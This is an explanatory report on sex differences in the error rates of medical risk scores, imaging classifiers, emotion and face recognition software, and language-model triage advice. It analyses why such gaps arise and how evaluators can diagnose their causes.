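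The AUROC was 0.82 in women and 0.86 in men, and the gap appeared in both countries. The score also underestimated the risk of death, more so in women. Median predicted risk in the UK was higher for women than for men (2.5% against 1.7%), but so was actual mortality (5.8% against 3.9%). Among patients in the low-to-intermediate group, with a predicted risk of 3% or less, women were more likely to die than men.

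The calibration curve is the best evidence of a fault here, because it compares women and men with the same predicted risk. Wenzl and colleagues also report a higher false omission rate (one minus the NPV) in women, but this would occur even with equal error rates, because women died more often. The results are somewhat uncertain because the UK registry recorded the heart failure grade for only half of its patients, and the researchers had to estimate it for the rest.

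One possible source of error in the score is creatinine. A lower level usually suggests healthier kidneys, but women typically have lower levels than men with equally healthy kidneys, and the score does not adjust for this. In the UK data, women had worse kidney function than men on a measure that adjusts for sex, even though their median creatinine was lower (0.9 against 1.1 mg/dL).

It is harder to say how many women missed treatment as a result. Wenzl and colleagues think the score probably kept some women from early invasive care. But the Swiss doctors do not seem to have followed it closely, so a higher score would not necessarily have changed a woman's care. Among women with treatment data, 81% of those in the low-to-intermediate group had an early invasive procedure, compared with 75% in the high-risk group. The pattern was the same in men, at 85% and 78%.

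### A separate model for each sex

Wenzl and colleagues then developed GRACE 3.0, which uses the same eight measurements and the old score's estimate, but has separate machine learning models for women and men. They trained these models on 309,083 UK patients and tested them on another 77,508 from the UK and on the 20,727 Swiss patients.

| Score and patients | AUROC, women | AUROC, men |
|---|---|---|
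| GRACE 2.0, UK and Switzerland | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GRACE 3.0, UK test patients | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GRACE 3.0, Switzerland | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The new score ranked patients of both sexes more accurately than the old one in both test sets, but it left the gap between women and men at 4 points. In the Swiss data, the published intervals for women and men imply a range of about 1 to 7 points for the gap. A shortage of women in the training data probably did not cause the gap, since the women's model was trained on roughly 112,000 women. Deaths in women may be harder to predict from these eight measurements.

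Calibration improved more clearly. Wenzl and colleagues describe it as good in both sexes, and the new estimates moved patients across the 3% line.

| Patients who changed group | Up to high risk | Down to low-to-intermediate risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK women | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| UK men | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Swiss women | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Swiss men | 2.2% | 7.2% |

In the UK, the high-risk group gained about 5 women in every 100. In Switzerland, it gained fewer than 1 in every 100, and the main effect was to move men out of the group. Mortality in the low-to-intermediate group did not rise for either sex.

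Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues (2025) then tested the score more widely in *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*. Their study included 609,063 patients in ten countries, but 400,054 of them came from the UK registry that had supplied the training data. They tested the in-hospital model on the other 209,009, who came from seven countries. Of these patients, about 70,000 were women and 83% were Swedish.

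The pooled AUROC was 0.90 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.91), 2 points higher than that of GRACE 2.0. It ranged from 0.85 in Spain to 0.92 in Czechia, but the Spanish sample had only 310 women and 751 men, and the interval for its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.99. The article describes the results for women and men only as "helpful predictive performance across sex-specific subgroups" and leaves the figures to an appendix. The main results should have included the AUROC and calibration curve for each sex, because 6,373 deaths would have made them precise enough to show whether the 4-point gap persists outside the UK and Switzerland.

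A better risk estimate helps only if it leads to better treatment. Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues point out that the effect of early invasive management did not differ between GRACE risk groups in combined analyses of trials. They therefore built another model to predict how much a patient would benefit, using data from a Danish trial that randomly assigned 2,147 patients to early or delayed procedures.

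Among 1,036 trial patients held out for testing, early treatment reduced deaths and serious heart problems in those with a high predicted benefit (hazard ratio 0.60, interval 0.41 to 0.88) but made no clear difference to the others (1.06, 0.80 to 1.40). The patients with a high predicted benefit were younger than the rest and more often women. Old age raises the risk of death, so a rule based on risk alone could pass over some of the women whom early treatment would help most. The trial was small for this purpose, and the researchers present the model as a guide for future trials, not for treatment.

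### Pneumonia on chest radiographs

Research on chest radiographs has often concentrated on underdiagnosis, in which a program clears a patient who is ill. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, July 2026) cites a 2021 article by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on underdiagnosis in under-served patients as part of the evidence that such programs often do worse for women. In its own results, the difference between women and men was clearer in false alarms than in underdiagnosis.

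The researchers used a public collection of 26,684 radiographs on which experts had marked signs of pneumonia. Before training, they set aside a test set with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 non-cases of each sex. This test set is far smaller than the heart attack registries, but its prevalence is 50% in both women and men, so even measures that depend on prevalence are comparable. The researchers trained an image-recognition network five times from different random starting points, averaged the five predictions for each patient, and applied the same threshold to women and men.

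| | Men | Women | Sex gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 | +4.5 points (0.2 to 9.1) |
| Pneumonia cases found | 205 of 250 | 200 of 250 | +2.0 points (−4.9 to 9.0) |
| False alarms | 55 of 250 | 73 of 250 | −7.3 points (−14.5 to −0.6) |
| Brier score | 0.140 | 0.170 | −0.030 (−0.060 to −0.003) |

The program found almost the same number of cases in women and men, but raised a third more false alarms in women. Haupt and colleagues say false alarms could lead to further imaging, unnecessary antibiotics and avoidable admissions. They also warn that there would be more false alarms in a clinic than in the test set, because fewer clinic patients have pneumonia. If 10% of patients had pneumonia, the same error rates would produce about 263 false alarms per thousand women and 198 per thousand men. Of the patients flagged, 23% of the women and 29% of the men would have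 pneumonia.

The evidence for the false alarm gap is borderline. Haupt and colleagues' bootstrap interval for the gap just excludes zero, but Newcombe's method, applied to the counts of 55 and 73, gives −14.8 to 0.5 points, which just includes it. The study also doesn't show that sensitivity is equal, since the interval extends to 9 more cases found per hundred in men. With 250 cases of each sex, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

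The researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map for each prediction, to see which parts of the image influenced the program. On average, 64.7% of the heat lay within the lungs for men and 60.8% for women. The share was lowest for false alarms in women, at 42.0%. Breast tissue or the edges of the image may have misled the program, but Haupt and colleagues did not test this. They caution that the heat maps are coarse and often spill over onto ribs and borders.

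### A remedy that moved the errors

Haupt and colleagues then retrained the network with two changes. Each batch of training images contained equal numbers of women and men with and without pneumonia. They also trained the network to make its internal description of each image less useful to a second network that predicted the patient's sex. They chose a threshold for each version of the network using separate validation data.

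| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases found, of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |

The false alarm gap narrowed from −7.3 points to −2.5 (interval −9.9 to 5.4), and the estimated sensitivity gap widened from 2.0 points to 5.6 (−0.6 to 12.2). Both new intervals include zero, so either gap could be zero after the change.

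The difference in false alarms between women and men fell from 18 to 6, mostly because men had 8 more false alarms, while women had only 4 fewer. For men, the retrained program behaved much like the old one with a lower threshold. It flagged more men, both ill and healthy, but was no better at ranking ill men above healthy ones.

Whether the new version helped women more than men depends on how harmful each type of error is. Men had 10 fewer missed pneumonias and 8 more false alarms, while women had 1 fewer missed pneumonia and 4 fewer false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as two false alarms, the change is equivalent to avoiding 12 false alarms for men and 6 for women. Men gain more whenever a missed pneumonia is at least one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. Haupt and colleagues accept that the new version is not fairer for every purpose. They suggest that it might suit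 a setting where false alarms lead to needless treatment, but screening may need to put sensitivity first.

Haupt and colleagues also tried each change alone. The AUROC gap was 2.7 points with balanced batches, 0.3 with the second network, and 2.6 with both. The intervals are each about 9 points wide and overlap almost entirely, so the results don't show which version is best. All the results come from one collection of images, and they call for tests at other hospitals.

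### Evaluations that found little difference

The kidney study provides one of the most precise findings of no gap. For injury of any severity at Michigan, the AUROC was 0.848 in women and 0.844 in men, based on several thousand affected stays of each sex. Even if repeated predictions for the same stay added no information, the interval for the gap would be about −1.2 to 0.4 points. An evaluator who had set a margin of 2 points in advance could have declared the model's ranking performance equivalent for women and men. The same model had a clear gap for stage 3 injury at the same hospital, so a result for one outcome does not carry over to a more severe one. Miss rates at a single threshold could still differ, because kidney injury was less common among the Michigan women than among the men.

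Two studies of kidney injury in intensive care also report similar results for women and men. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) followed up the concern about the veterans' data with two kinds of model. The researchers compared performance within each sex and tested whether models could transfer from men to women and from women to men. Their main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, varies with prevalence, so they first adjusted the groups to a common prevalence. After this adjustment, they found no problem with transfer in either model. Both models did worse in patients aged 16 to 30.

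*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both women and men for a warning system tested at several centres. The AUROC varied at least as much between diseases as between the sexes, and was about 0.79 in patients with sepsis or cirrhosis at outside hospitals. The researchers take the similar AUROCs in women and men as a sign that the system does not systematically overestimate risk in women, but the AUROC cannot support that conclusion because it does not measure calibration. A calibration curve for each sex would show whether the system overestimates risk in women.

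## Do the errors always fall on women?

In most of the clinical comparisons so far, women had the worse results. Classifiers of text and faces, and language models that give medical advice, show no such consistent pattern. Which sex has the worse results depends on the task, the program and the kind of error.

### Emotions in men's posts

The largest study to find a gap against men examined software that detects emotion in text. Companies and researchers use such classifiers to track the mood of customers or whole countries. Developers usually test them against labels from strangers who guess what the writer felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used the writers' own labels instead. It analyzed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network for sharing feelings where users tag each post with a mood. The posts came from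 146,883 people who described themselves as female or male.

The researchers picked 16 mood tags, such as "lonely" and "excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. They counted two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label for a negative post, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label for a post that its author tagged with an emotion.

Nine classifiers, some based on neural networks and some on word lists, were evaluated using tests and strict significance thresholds registered before the analysis. The table shows how often valence errors were significantly more common for men.

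| Level of detail | Comparisons | Error rate significantly higher for men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 115 |

The error rate was not significantly higher for women in any comparison. Nine language models, which the researchers added after registering the study, also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. All nine were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own computers to protect users' privacy, so the result may not hold for the large commercial models of late 2026.

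Smirnov and colleagues divided each classifier's sensitivity for women by its sensitivity for men. On average, sensitivity was higher for women by 24% for "excited", 16% for "lonely", 9% for "sad" and 4% for "annoyed". At the average ratio, a classifier that recognised 70% of women's lonely posts would recognise about 61% of men's. Sensitivity was more than 10% higher for women in nearly half of the combinations of model and mood tag. A researcher comparing a group of women with a group of men could mistake a gap of that size for a real difference in feeling. For comparison, earlier research measured a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain. Most comparisons are between groups whose shares of women differ less. If the share of women among the people posting rose from 50% to 60%, loneliness would appear to increase by only about 1.4%.

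The average user wrote about twelve posts, but the significance tests treat posts as independent, which makes the p-values too small. Even one post per person would leave a sample of almost 147,000, though, and the direction of the difference hardly varied. A bigger limitation is that every post in the analysis had an emotional tag. The study therefore can't show how often classifiers detect emotion in neutral posts, and a classifier that tends to label women's writing as emotional would make fewer salience errors for women for that reason alone. That tendency would not explain the valence errors, which were more common for men in both positive and negative posts.

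People also seem to make more errors on men's writing. In another dataset, writers of known gender described 1,001 events that had made them feel a given emotion, and five readers tried to name the emotion. The readers' majority choice was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's (p = 0.047).

### Anorexia on Twitter

A second study of social media found a gap in the opposite direction. Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, trained five kinds of classifier to recognise Spanish-speaking Twitter users with signs of anorexia. The data consisted of 177 cases (127 female, 50 male) and 326 controls (157 female, 169 male). Psychologists and psychiatrists labelled the users from their tweets, without meeting them. Software inferred each user's gender from the name, profile and picture,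 and was right about 84% of the time in a manual check.

The pooled miss rate was between 4% and 6%, and most of the models had about twice as high a miss rate for female cases as for male cases. With so few cases, the difference is only a few people. If a model missed 7 of the 127 women and 1 of the 50 men, the interval for the sex gap would be −9 to 5 points, which includes zero.

The study's other figures are harder to reconcile. Its abstract gives miss rates of 8.2% for women and 0.5% for men, and a later table gives 13.6% and 1.2% for logistic regression. Missing just one man out of 50 would be a miss rate of 2%, which is higher than both figures for men.

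The accuracy and F1 scores in the same table suggest an explanation. Accuracy for men was 94.8%, or about 11 errors among 219 men. With only 50 male cases, 11 errors would limit F1 to 0.90, yet the table gives 0.968. The figures for both women and men fit if the program treated the controls, not the people with anorexia, as the positive class. In that case, the published "false negative rates" are false alarm rates, and the counts for logistic regression would be roughly as follows.

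| | Women | Men | Sex gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 37 of 127 (29%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | −11 points (−23 to 4) |
| Controls flagged | 21 of 157 (13%) | 2 of 169 (1%) | −12 points (−18 to −7) |

On this reading, there is strong evidence of extra false alarms among women but only suggestive evidence of extra misses. The accuracy figures imply more false alarms among women even on the published reading. Either way, the classifier worked less well for women, although they made up 72% of the cases it learned from. Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap.

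### Face recognition

The best-known finding of worse results for women comes from *Gender Shades* (2018). Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared the results by gender and skin type. The error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites this as an example of failures that pooled accuracy hides. After the companies updated their products, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them and in 2019 reported error rates for darker-skinned women of about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM.

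Face recognition, unlike gender classification, tests whether two photographs show the same person. The software makes a false match when it treats two people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of one person. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), researchers agree that accuracy is lower for women, who often have higher rates of both errors. If both rates are higher, a separate threshold for women could lower one only by raising the other.

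The main official tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reported in 2019 that most algorithms performed differently across groups. The differences are much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* described 2022 results that compared the error rate for the worst-served group with the geometric mean, a kind of average, across all groups. The worst rate was nearly always less than twice the average for false non-matches, but between 6 and more than 300 times the average for false matches.

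NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two errors to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph, such as whether the lighting was poor or the camera was at the wrong height. False matches also occur with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group than from another. The page's summary tables, last updated in March 2025, list the ratio of women's to men's false match rates for each algorithm. They give no such ratio for false non-matches, which they summarise by region of birth.

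NIST also tests searches, in which an algorithm compares one photograph with a large collection, and reports both error rates for women and men from four regions. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, one algorithm produces about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of that difference arises because the collection holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gives a search more chances to match one by mistake. Another algorithm's rate for East Asian women is no more than three times its rate for Eastern European women. Because results vary so much, a single figure for "women" would be a poor description of current face recognition, and a buyer needs the results for the particular algorithm.

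An error does not always harm the person in the photograph. NIST gives the example of a missed match that helps someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. But a false match on a surveillance camera can get an innocent person thrown out of a stadium.

### Emergency advice from language models

In August 2026, Les Nouvelles News reported in *À symptômes égaux, l’IA envoie les hommes aux urgences, pas les femmes* that several language models recommend emergency care much more often to young men than to young women with the same complaint. The report is probably based on a June experiment described in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026). Wong gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's stated age and gender. Each model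 answered each version 30 times, and the table shows how often it recommended the emergency room.

| Stated age | Gemini 3.5 Flash, women | Gemini 3.5 Flash, men | Claude Sonnet 4.6, women | Claude Sonnet 4.6, men | GPT-5.4-mini, women | GPT-5.4-mini, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 23% | 7% | 97% | 7% | 67% |
| 38 | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| 65 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

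The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. One cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which mostly affects women of childbearing age, and another is a tumour. Wong argues that the models attributed young women's symptoms to intracranial hypertension and therefore recommended only a doctor's appointment, although that condition can also cause permanent loss of sight. The answers only partly fit this explanation. Claude named the condition for every 25-year-old, male or female, but also listed a possible tumour or other mass in 97% of its answers about the men. GPT-5.4-mini sent two-thirds of the young men to the emergency room but mentioned a tumour or other mass for only a third of them.

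All 30 answers concern one case, so they show only how consistently a model treats that case. Another set of symptoms could give a different result. Wong also had no clinicians' judgments to compare the answers with, so the experiment cannot establish whether the models sent too few women to the emergency room or too many men.

Young and Matthews tested many more cases, using 9,346 visits to a Boston emergency department. They wrote a short summary of each visit and made a copy with the opposite sex and a different first name. Five language models then rated the urgency of every version on a five-level scale.

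Many ratings changed, but not necessarily because of the swap. In another condition, the researchers removed the name, age and sex, which made the two versions of each case identical, so any changes there are random variation between runs. The last column shows the number of cases in which the female version got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the male version did.

| Model | Rating changed after swap | Rating changed with identical text | Women less urgent ÷ men less urgent (95% interval) |
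|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because more than 5% of ratings changed. But DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed at least as many ratings, to within a tenth of a percentage point, when the two texts were identical. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random variation should favour neither sex. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 765 cases and the man less urgent in about 356. When the researchers changed the sex but kept the name, the ratio of these two counts was still 1.57. Two models more often rated the woman less urgent,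 two showed no clear direction, and Nemotron rated the man less urgent slightly more often.

The tendency to rate women as less urgent was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent than the man in 91 cases and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini showed this tendency only from age 45, and most strongly from 65, whereas the gap in Wong's headache case had disappeared by 65. A result for one complaint is therefore a poor guide to others, even among models from the same company.

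### Swapping the sex or comparing real people

Both triage experiments used a sex-swap test, in which the evaluator changes the stated sex in an otherwise identical case and checks whether the output changes. This test isolates the effect of the stated sex and needs neither a diagnosis nor a large sample of women. Stratified evaluation compares the outputs for real women and men with their actual diagnoses, and a classifier can pass either test and fail the other.

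The emotion classifiers pass the swap test because their only input is the text of a post, so changing the gender on the author's profile could not change their output. They still fail the stratified evaluation because they make more errors on men's posts.

GRACE 3.0, a heart attack risk score, uses a separate model for each sex, so changing a patient's recorded sex will usually change the predicted risk even if the measurements stay the same. Its developers found good calibration in both women and men. The change in output is part of what makes the predictions accurate, because the same measurement can indicate a different risk in women than in men.

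DeepSeek may be another example. Young and Matthews found that, among patients it rated equally urgent, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They present this as good calibration alongside a failed swap test. But their description suggests that the comparison included the swapped copies. If so, the "women" and "men" were largely the same patients, and their admission rates were almost guaranteed to be close.

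A stratified evaluation of the headache case would need records of real women and men who came to a doctor with these symptoms, and their final diagnoses. If the model missed a larger share of the women who needed emergency care than of the men who did, the lower referral rate for women would be an error. If it missed equally small shares of both, it might still be sending some men to the emergency room unnecessarily.

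## Why do error rates differ between the sexes, and does a difference prove the model unfair?

A classifier can miss a larger share of ill women than of ill men even if its risk estimates are accurate for both. Suppose a test puts each patient's risk of a disease at either 10% or 60%, and both figures are correct for women and men. A clinic flags everyone at 60%, which is a fifth of the women and half of the men.

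| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (flagged) | 200, of whom 120 ill | 500, of whom 300 ill |
| Low risk (not flagged) | 800, of whom 80 ill | 500, of whom 50 ill |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 86% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 31% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| NPV | 90% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both sexes, so a flagged woman is as likely to be ill as a flagged man. But 80 of the 200 ill women had the low-risk result, compared with 50 of the 350 ill men, so the clinic misses 40% of ill women and 14% of ill men.

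The clinic could close this gap in two ways, but both have serious drawbacks. To find 86% of the ill women, it would have to flag about 514 of the 800 low-risk women, picked at random because the test doesn't distinguish between them. It would find 51 more ill women but raise 463 more false alarms, and men with the same 10% risk would not be flagged. Alternatively, the clinic could stop flagging 30% of the high-risk men. Sensitivity would then be 60% in both sexes, but the clinic would miss 90 more ill men without helping any women.

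### Five causes and their patterns

Other gaps come from a fault in the training data, the threshold or the recorded diagnoses. Separate figures for women and men narrow down the cause, but an evaluator usually needs a further check to identify it.

| Cause | Pattern in the figures | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few women in the training data | Lower AUROC in women, often with worse calibration | Retrain with more women but the same total number of patients, and see whether results for women improve |
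| The disease or a blood marker differs by sex | The same score means a different risk in each sex, or AUROC stays lower in one sex however large the training set | See whether sex still predicts the disease among people with the same measurements |
| Different prevalence or mix of risk | Good calibration in both sexes, but usually more misses and fewer false alarms in the sex at lower risk | Weight the patients so that both sexes have the same mix of risk, and see whether the gap disappears |
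| One threshold for two score distributions | Similar AUROC, but one sex has more misses and fewer false alarms | Plot the scores for each sex and check calibration at the threshold |
| Diagnoses that miss disease in one sex | Possibly no gap at all | Have experts diagnose a random sample of each sex afresh, including people whom doctors never tested |

The causes of a gap in error rates overlap. A shared threshold produces a gap only if women's and men's scores differ, and women's scores may be lower because their risk is lower or because the model underestimates it. Checking calibration separately for each sex shows which of these explains the lower scores.

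### Too few women in the training data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on the sex ratio of training data, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest conditions in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The training sets were the same size, and the researchers gave women and men the same number of cases of each condition, so prevalence could not explain the results.

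Networks trained only on men's images ranked women's images less accurately than networks trained only on women's, and the reverse held for men's images. When women made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUROC for women was significantly lower than with an even split. Networks trained on an even split performed about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The same tendency appeared in two other network designs and in CheXpert, a second X-ray collection.

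Larrazabal and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their experiment does not show how miss rates change at a threshold. They also compared results from 20 random splits of the same images, which tends to make p-values too small, as in the liver studies. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points out that some large gaps remained after balanced training, in favour of women for some diseases and men for others, so the sex ratio did not explain everything.

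Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on both collections with one image per patient. For most combinations of disease and collection, the networks did not always do better on the sex that dominated the training data, although they should have if the sex ratio were the only cause. Networks trained on NIH images recognised pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, better in men even when every training image came from a woman, while those trained on CheXpert images recognised it better in women.

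One theory was that breast tissue obscures the lungs, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped off the lower two-fifths of every image. They then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large pneumothorax gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. That suggests a problem in the NIH test data, not in the network or in women's anatomy. Wrong labels are one possible cause, since the researchers found signs that many NIH images labelled "no finding" did show disease.

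In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a group's share of the training data matters depends on how differently a network represents the two groups internally. If the network represents ill women much like ill men, and healthy women much like healthy men, it can learn what it needs for women from images of men. Across image and text data, groups that the network separated more clearly were more sensitive to their share of the training data. In two large X-ray models, balancing women and men had little effect, but balancing the type of image raised accuracy by about 3 points. This result does not refute Larrazabal and colleagues, because they retrained whole networks. Alloula and colleagues adjusted only a small part of the two large models, and in their other experiments the effects were up to ten times stronger when they retrained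 the whole network.

Observational evidence is mixed on whether the make-up of the training data explains these differences. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links it to an X-ray model's better performance for men in three collections. But *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* found that Sybil, which estimates lung cancer risk from CT scans, seemed to do better for women although 58% of its training data came from men. Experiments are more informative. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), models did better for men when men supplied at least three-quarters of the training data, and about equally well for both sexes when the data were balanced. A severe shortage of women in the training data can clearly harm a model's performance for them, but a modest male majority is a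 weak explanation for a difference until someone retrains the model without that majority.

### Would separate models help?

More data will not remove a gap if the measurements mean different things in women and men. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a study of 19,501 people in which a troponin level of 10 ng/L multiplied the hazard of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 9.7 in women and 5.6 in men, compared with the lowest levels. Each ratio is relative to that sex's own baseline, so a woman's absolute risk at 10 ng/L need not be higher than a man's. Adding sex to a logistic regression would not capture the difference between these ratios, because it shifts every woman's score by the same amount. The model would also need a term that lets the weight on troponin differ by sex.

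Separate models let every measurement count differently, but each has only part of the data to learn from. Four recent studies tried them:

- Markus, in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, predicted dementia and hospital readmission from Dutch primary care records.
- *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* is about a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery.
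- *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026) covers fatty liver disease in heart patients.
- *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* predicts post-traumatic stress disorder a year after an injury or similar trauma.

| Prediction | AUROC, joint model | AUROC, separate models |
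|---|---|---|
| Dementia | women 0.838, men 0.849 | women 0.837, men 0.840 |
| Readmission | women 0.626, men 0.616 | women 0.629, men 0.611 |
| Aneurysm, average of five splits | women 0.80, men 0.72 | women 0.87, men 0.82 |
| Fatty liver | both together 0.77 | women 0.68, men 0.79 |
| PTSD, new patients | both together 0.73 | women 0.57, men 0.74 |

Markus had by far the most data, with 30,985 patients for dementia and 44,938 for readmission, and found no gain from separate models. For dementia, they even widened the gaps in error rates.

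The aneurysm study found a clear gain in AUROC, but its accuracy figures imply that it tested the separate models on only 31 women and 75 men. It tested the joint model on a different set of patients, and average accuracy for women fell from 86% to 82%. The fatty liver study tested its models on 79 women and 55 men. If about two-thirds of each sex had the disease, the interval for the gap between the women's and men's models would run from about −5 to 28 points.

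The PTSD models show that testing on patients from the same source as the training data can be misleading. All of the models had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in those patients. In new patients, the women's model detected 3% of cases, the men's model 53%, and the joint model 68%.

Training a model on one sex and testing it on the other can also show whether the same patterns predict disease in both. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,006 hospital patients. Models trained on men worked slightly better on women than models trained on women did on men, but no AUROC exceeded about 0.61, so the models had little predictive ability to transfer. Separate models look worthwhile mainly when each sex has plenty of cases, as in the GRACE 3.0 heart attack score.

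### One threshold, two distributions

In X-ray models, sex gaps arise more often at the shared threshold than in how the models rank patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* evaluated 117 X-ray models, each with a single threshold chosen to find 80% of cases overall. In four of five X-ray collections, no model had a significant sex gap in AUROC, which measures ranking. In the fifth, 8 of 54 models had a significant gap, mostly for an enlarged heart, which the models recognised better in women.

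False alarm rates differed significantly between women and men in 93 of 117 models in one large hospital collection and in 55 of 117 in another. The sex with fewer false alarms also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of the 117 models in the first collection and 87 in the second, compared with about 59 expected by chance in each. The tests could typically detect only AUROC gaps above about 3.5 points, so small differences in ranking may also exist.

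A much smaller study outside imaging, *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* (Hwang, Son and colleagues, 2026), shows the same pattern. It followed 96 people with unstable ankles for two years. The model ranked women and men about equally well, but at one threshold it identified 26 of the 28 men who were injured again and only 8 of the 13 women. Reinjury was twice as common in men, so even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have missed a larger share of the reinjuries in women.

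### Labels that miss disease in women

A stratified evaluation treats the recorded diagnoses as the truth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are ill, but doctors have diagnosed 180 of the ill men and only 120 of the ill women. Classifier A imitates the doctors. In both sexes, it flags 90% of diagnosed patients, 10% of ill patients whom the doctors missed, and 10% of healthy people. Classifier B detects the disease itself, and flags 90% of all ill people and 10% of healthy people.

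| | A, women | A, men | B, women | B, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by the records | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate, by the records | 10% | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| True sensitivity | 58% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| True false alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Classifier A misses 84 ill women and 36 ill men, although it appears to work equally well for both sexes when judged against the records. Classifier B appears to raise too many false alarms in women, but nearly half of these are real cases that the doctors overlooked.

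Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied to the 2021 article on underdiagnosis in chest X-rays by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. The test data in the 2021 study were a random part of the same records as the training data, so any bias in the diagnoses would be in both. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test could show a disparity for a fair model or none for an unfair one. They recommend labelling the images again, because a different threshold cannot correct inconsistent diagnoses.

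Biased labels can arise in ordinary care. Chang and Sjoding (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men at the same risk, the records will miss more disease in women. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) gives the example of women whose care is delayed because their heart symptoms differ from men's.

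Heart attack diagnoses show how large the effect could be. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,126 patients with suspected heart disease. Doctors had been using a troponin test with a threshold of 50 ng/L for everyone. A more sensitive test, with thresholds of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men, raised the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%. By the newer standard, a classifier trained on the older diagnoses would have learned that about half of the women with heart attacks had not had one.

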